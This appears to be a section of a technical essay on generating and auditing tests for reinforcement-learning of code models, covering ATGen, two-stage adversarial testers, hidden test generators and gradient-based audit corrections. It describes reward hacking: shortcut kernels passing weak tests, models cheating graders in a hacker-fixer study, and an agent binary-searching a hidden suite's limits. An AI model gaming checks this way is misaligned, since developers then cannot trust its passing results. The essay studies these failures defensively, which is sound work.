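An early experiment in evolving tests and programs against each other also used sorting networks. In a study published in 1990, Daniel Hillis used simulated evolution to search for 16-input networks with as few comparators as possible. The best known network had 60. When he evolved only the networks, the best result had 65. When he also evolved a population of small groups of test lists, selected for making the networks fail, the search found a network with 61.

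Hillis's explanation was that most tests soon become uninformative because nearly every surviving network passes them. Evolving tests keep moving to the inputs that the current networks still get wrong. With a fixed generator, by contrast, the faults that remain as training proceeds are increasingly on inputs the tests rarely reach.

Current methods use language models that read a program before writing a test for it. Reading can be far more efficient than sampling. The ReLU program from KernelBench returns its input whenever the shape is 4,096 by 393,216, and a reader who sees this needs only one test, a tensor of that shape with some negative numbers. Zhang and colleagues, who reported that program, propose having a model read each kernel, identify assumptions such as "inputs are positive", and write inputs that break them.

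Targeted tests are efficient, but passing 100 of them puts no upper limit on the program's failure rate, because the classical bound requires inputs that are independent of the program. A developer who wants such a limit still needs a separate batch of random tests.

### How much trained testers find

*ATGen* (2025) trains a language model to read a task and a faulty program, then write a test with an input and the expected output. The model earns rewards for stating the correct output and for making the faulty program fail. Once it can make a given program fail, the system samples new programs from GPT-4o-mini and looks for one that passes the current test but fails the human-written tests.

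The 7-billion-parameter version produced a correct test that exposed the fault in 36.99% of cases, compared with 16.24% for an earlier method trained on a fixed set of examples and 23.38% for GPT-4-turbo. Most of this gain came from reinforcement learning, because the same model still reached 34.02% when trained without the changing supply of faulty programs. On the hardest third of the faults, the full method succeeded in 21.05% of cases.

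Ten tests will find fewer faults than one would calculate from the 21% average. They would find any given fault 91% of the time if each had an independent 21% chance of exposing it, but a tester may nearly always find some faults and never find others, in which case additional tests add little. The same study also used the generated tests to select the best of several candidate programs. With ten tests per candidate, the selection was correct 35.00% of the time, compared with 30.67% for the earlier method and 38.33% for human-written tests. Using more than ten brought no further improvement, which is consistent with a tester repeatedly missing the same faults.

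A tester that has to predict the correct output also tends to avoid the most revealing inputs, because their outputs are often hard to work out. When *ATGen* gave credit for exposing a fault even if the predicted output was wrong, 62.56% of inputs exposed one, up from 47.09% under the usual reward. But the accuracy of the predicted outputs fell from 65.64% to 44.67%, so the share of usable tests stayed near 30%. If a trusted reference program supplied the outputs, the developer wouldn't need the predictions, and the reward that produced more revealing inputs would be better.

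*Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* avoids part of this conflict by training in two stages. In the first, the model earns a reward for any new test that agrees with a reference solution. In the second, the test must also catch a wrong program that the policy itself recently wrote. Without the first stage, a small model earned almost no reward for a long time because it could rarely meet both conditions at once.

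The same model writes programs and tests. In the 7-billion-parameter version, training raised the share of correct programs on the LiveCodeBench benchmark from 28.56% to 37.03%. When the trained model wrote 32 programs per problem and selected one using its own tests, the figure rose to 48.79%. The untrained model reached 43.01% with the same procedure. The model's programs were graded only on the data set's existing tests, so these gains don't show what happens when generated tests determine the reward.

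The study also proves a bound on how often such a selection picks a wrong program when at least one candidate is correct. With N candidates and K independent tests in total, the probability is at most

(N−1) × exp(−K(δ−α)²/2)

Here α is the share of tests with a wrong expected output, and δ is the chance that a test exposes the hardest-to-expose wrong candidate. The bound assumes that δ is larger than α. If one candidate has a fault that the tester never triggers, δ is 0 and the guarantee disappears, just as the classical one does when θ_D is 0. Even when the assumption holds, the bound for the experiment's 32 candidates and 32 tests gives no information unless δ exceeds α by more than 46 percentage points.

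*Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses tests written against faulty programs as a reward. A language model first writes programs that pass some of a problem's original tests but not all. A model then reads batches of these programs and writes tests meant to make them fail. The pipeline discards tests that every program passes, groups the rest by which programs fail them, and takes tests from each group so that the final suite covers different kinds of mistakes.

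In one experiment, Qwen3-32B was trained on about 3,300 contest problems with roughly 40 tests each. The model scored 65.41 on LiveCodeBench when trained with tests from an existing collection and 67.84 with a new test suite. Adding partial credit for programs that pass only some tests raised the score to 68.39. Selecting tests from the existing collection by which faulty programs they catch gave 66.91, so much of the benefit came from choosing tests better rather than writing new ones.

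Targeted tests can also be wrong. In this pipeline, a checking program rejected about 30% of the generated tests as invalid, and a manual inspection found that about 10% of those it accepted were also invalid. If these errors were spread evenly, a suite of 40 tests would contain about four that a correct program could fail. Partial credit is meant to reduce this problem, but it helps only slightly, because a program that passes 39 of 40 tests earns less than a tenth of the full reward.

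A more basic limit of all three methods is that they use the existing tests to decide which programs are faulty. *ATGen* looks for programs that fail the human-written tests, the two-stage method looks for programs that fail at least one test in the data set, and Zhang, Yan and colleagues look for programs that fail some of the original tests. If none of those tests contains a list of more than 50 elements, the faulty sorting program counts as correct in all three, and no tester earns a reward for exposing its fault. A tester trained on other programs might still try a long list, but nothing in its training specifically encourages this. Where a reference program exists, developers could avoid the problem by rewarding any valid input on which the reference and the tested program produce different outputs, whether or not the existing tests had exposed a fault.

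The same adversarial approach can strengthen the code that grades programs. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) had one model look for ways to pass without solving the task and another repair the grader. This cut the rate at which a stronger model cheated successfully from 76% to 0% on KernelBench, but only from 39% to 17% on Terminal Bench, a set of command-line tasks.

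### Hiding the test generator

A policy can't copy the generator's limits from the prompt if the prompt doesn't contain them. Zhang and colleagues removed the input-generating function and all concrete sizes from the prompts for the four kernel problems where shortcuts had survived their tests with rescaled and negated inputs. The prompts kept the reference program and a description of each tensor's dimensions, such as "batch size, sequence length, input size". None of the new kernels contained the earlier shortcuts. For example, the kernel for cumulative products no longer stopped when the product reached zero.

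Four problems are too few to show how well this works. The original shortcuts also came from the fastest of several attempts, so some might have been unusual. If a model writes a particular shortcut in 20% of attempts, a single new attempt will lack it 80% of the time even with the old prompt, and single new attempts at four such problems will all lack their shortcuts 41% of the time.

Not every shortcut depended on knowing the inputs. Zhang and colleagues attribute the hinge-loss kernel's mix-up of rows and columns to the model's knowledge that the test values were positive, but a programmer could easily make the same mistake without that knowledge. The kernel would still pass if the prompt omitted the generator, because the tests wouldn't change.

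Hiding the sizes also has drawbacks. Zhang and colleagues didn't apply the method to the whole benchmark because they had to write the descriptions by hand. Without exact sizes, a model also can't use the shape specialisation that makes many kernels fast. A developer could keep the sizes in the prompt and hide only the range of values, but that would still reveal which shape to special-case.

During training, a policy can learn through the reward to exploit a test generator that its prompt doesn't describe. Suppose a policy writes a kernel without code for negative inputs in 1% of its attempts. About 15% of groups of 16 attempts then contain at least one such kernel. If the hidden generator produces no negative inputs and the reward includes a speed bonus, that kernel passes, earns more reward than the others and becomes more likely. Similarly, the models that learned to write "python" for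 an arithmetic checker had no description of the checker.

A system that adjusts its programs deliberately could learn the limits faster. Suppose a stored suite includes lists up to some maximum length between 1 and 100,000. A program that sorts correctly only up to length L passes if L is at least that maximum. An agent could find the maximum from 17 pass-or-fail results by setting L to the middle of the remaining range each time. Zhang and colleagues raise a related concern that if feedback reveals which hidden tests failed, a model revising its kernel could adapt to those tests without fixing the fault.

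Hiding the generator works best against shortcuts that a model writes on its first attempt. During long training, hiding it can at most delay the model's adaptation, unless the developer also changes what the generator produces, for example by mixing in inputs from actual use.

### Auditing programs that pass

An audit applies a more reliable check to some of the programs that passed. Moya and colleagues proved that false passes can't be detected from the training record alone, and an audit provides the outside information needed. They also show how to use the results to change training.

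Let g be the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises the pass rate fastest, and let h be the corresponding direction for the probability of the false passes that audits have identified. Ordinary training moves the parameters along g. The corrected update is

g − λ × (h − ((g·h)/‖g‖²) × g)

where λ sets the strength of the correction. The expression in the outer brackets is the part of h that is perpendicular to g. Subtracting it makes the identified false passes less likely without changing how fast the pass rate is rising at that moment. Because every passing program is either correct or a false pass, any probability that the correction takes from false passes goes to correct programs.

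Removing the part of h that lies along g matters because the same parameters produce both correct programs and programs that pass falsely. In a simulation with a small neural network, Moya and colleagues found that subtracting all of h at first made both correct answers and false passes less likely. When they subtracted only the part perpendicular to g, false passes became less likely and correct answers more likely.

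The guarantee rests on the same assumptions as their theory of how false passes grow, and it requires the correction to outweigh the pressure from the reward towards false passes. The audits must also cover every false pass that the policy can write, or at least point the correction in a direction that reduces false passes overall. If these conditions hold throughout a period of training, the share q of false passes among passing programs at time t is at most

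q(0) × e^(−λκt) + (D/(4λκ)) × (1 − e^(−λκt))

Here D is an upper limit on the pressure towards false passes, and κ measures how effectively the correction can act on them. The initial share fades, but continuing pressure can leave a remainder of up to D/(4λκ), which is 2.5% if λκ is ten times D.

Moya and colleagues tested the correction on the digit-replacement task where ordinary GRPO ended with 99.4% of answers passing and 2.2% correct. The share of correct answers was 97.2% when they audited every passing answer and 95.2% when they audited a random quarter of them. Incomplete audits were therefore enough in practice, although the theorem assumes full coverage.

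This is strong evidence that partial audits can work, but the task was unusually easy to audit. Nearly all the false passes came from copying a hint in the prompt, so auditing one also showed how to suppress the others. Unrelated bugs in thousands of programs may have much less in common. The audits also compared every digit with a known answer, so they were always correct. For generated code, an audit could be a second generator with a wider range, a reviewer who reads the program, or a formal proof. An audit that runs 10,000 more tests from the original generator would still pass the sorting program that fails above 50 elements.

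Selecting programs for audit at random also matters. If every passing program has a one-in-four chance of an audit, counting each detected false pass four times gives the right correction on average. With rarer audits, the estimate becomes erratic. Suppose 500 programs pass at each step, ten of them are false passes, and the developer audits 1% of passing programs. About 90% of steps will have no audited false passes, and in the rest, each audited false pass will count 100 times.

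How practical audits are depends mostly on whether a person or a computer does them. If half of the 512 answers per step in R1-Zero's training had passed and developers had audited a quarter of those, that would have meant 64 audits per step, or about 666,000 over the whole run. A computer could run stronger tests on that many programs, but people couldn't review them all. If the stronger check takes little enough compute to run on every program, the simplest choice is to use it as the reward.

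Developers can also use audits just to measure the share of false passes, which takes far fewer audits. If a developer draws 300 passing programs at random from the current policy and a reliable audit finds no false passes, the share is below 1% with 95% confidence. This is the same classical formula, applied to programs instead of inputs. It works wherever the faults lie because the sample comes from the same distribution as the programs it describes. The estimate applies only to the policy at that point in training, so the developer has to repeat it later with new programs.

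### Costs and remaining failures

| Remedy | Main cost | Failures it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Checks based on the task's mathematics | Extra computation on each use, or one exhaustive test for a sorting network | Errors within the rounding tolerance, and all faults in tasks without suitable structure |
| Tests written after reading the program | Running a language model for each program, and usually a reference solution | Faults that the tester doesn't recognise |
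| Hiding the generator | Rewritten prompts and possibly slower programs | Faults written without knowledge of the tests, and shortcuts learned through the reward |
| Audits of passing programs | A more reliable check on a sample | Faults that the audit also misses, and false passes too rare to appear in the sample |

The faulty sort and the ReLU shortcut need different remedies. For the sort, checking each output is best because it takes little compute and catches every error. Hiding the generator doesn't help if the fault is an unintentional bug in the code for long lists.

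Checking a ReLU output completely takes about as much work as computing it, so doing this every time the kernel runs would cancel its speed advantage. Checking 20 random elements takes almost no work and would almost certainly expose the shortcut if half the output were wrong, but it would almost never find a single wrong element among 1.6 billion. Here it makes more sense for a tester to find the fault before release by reading the code.
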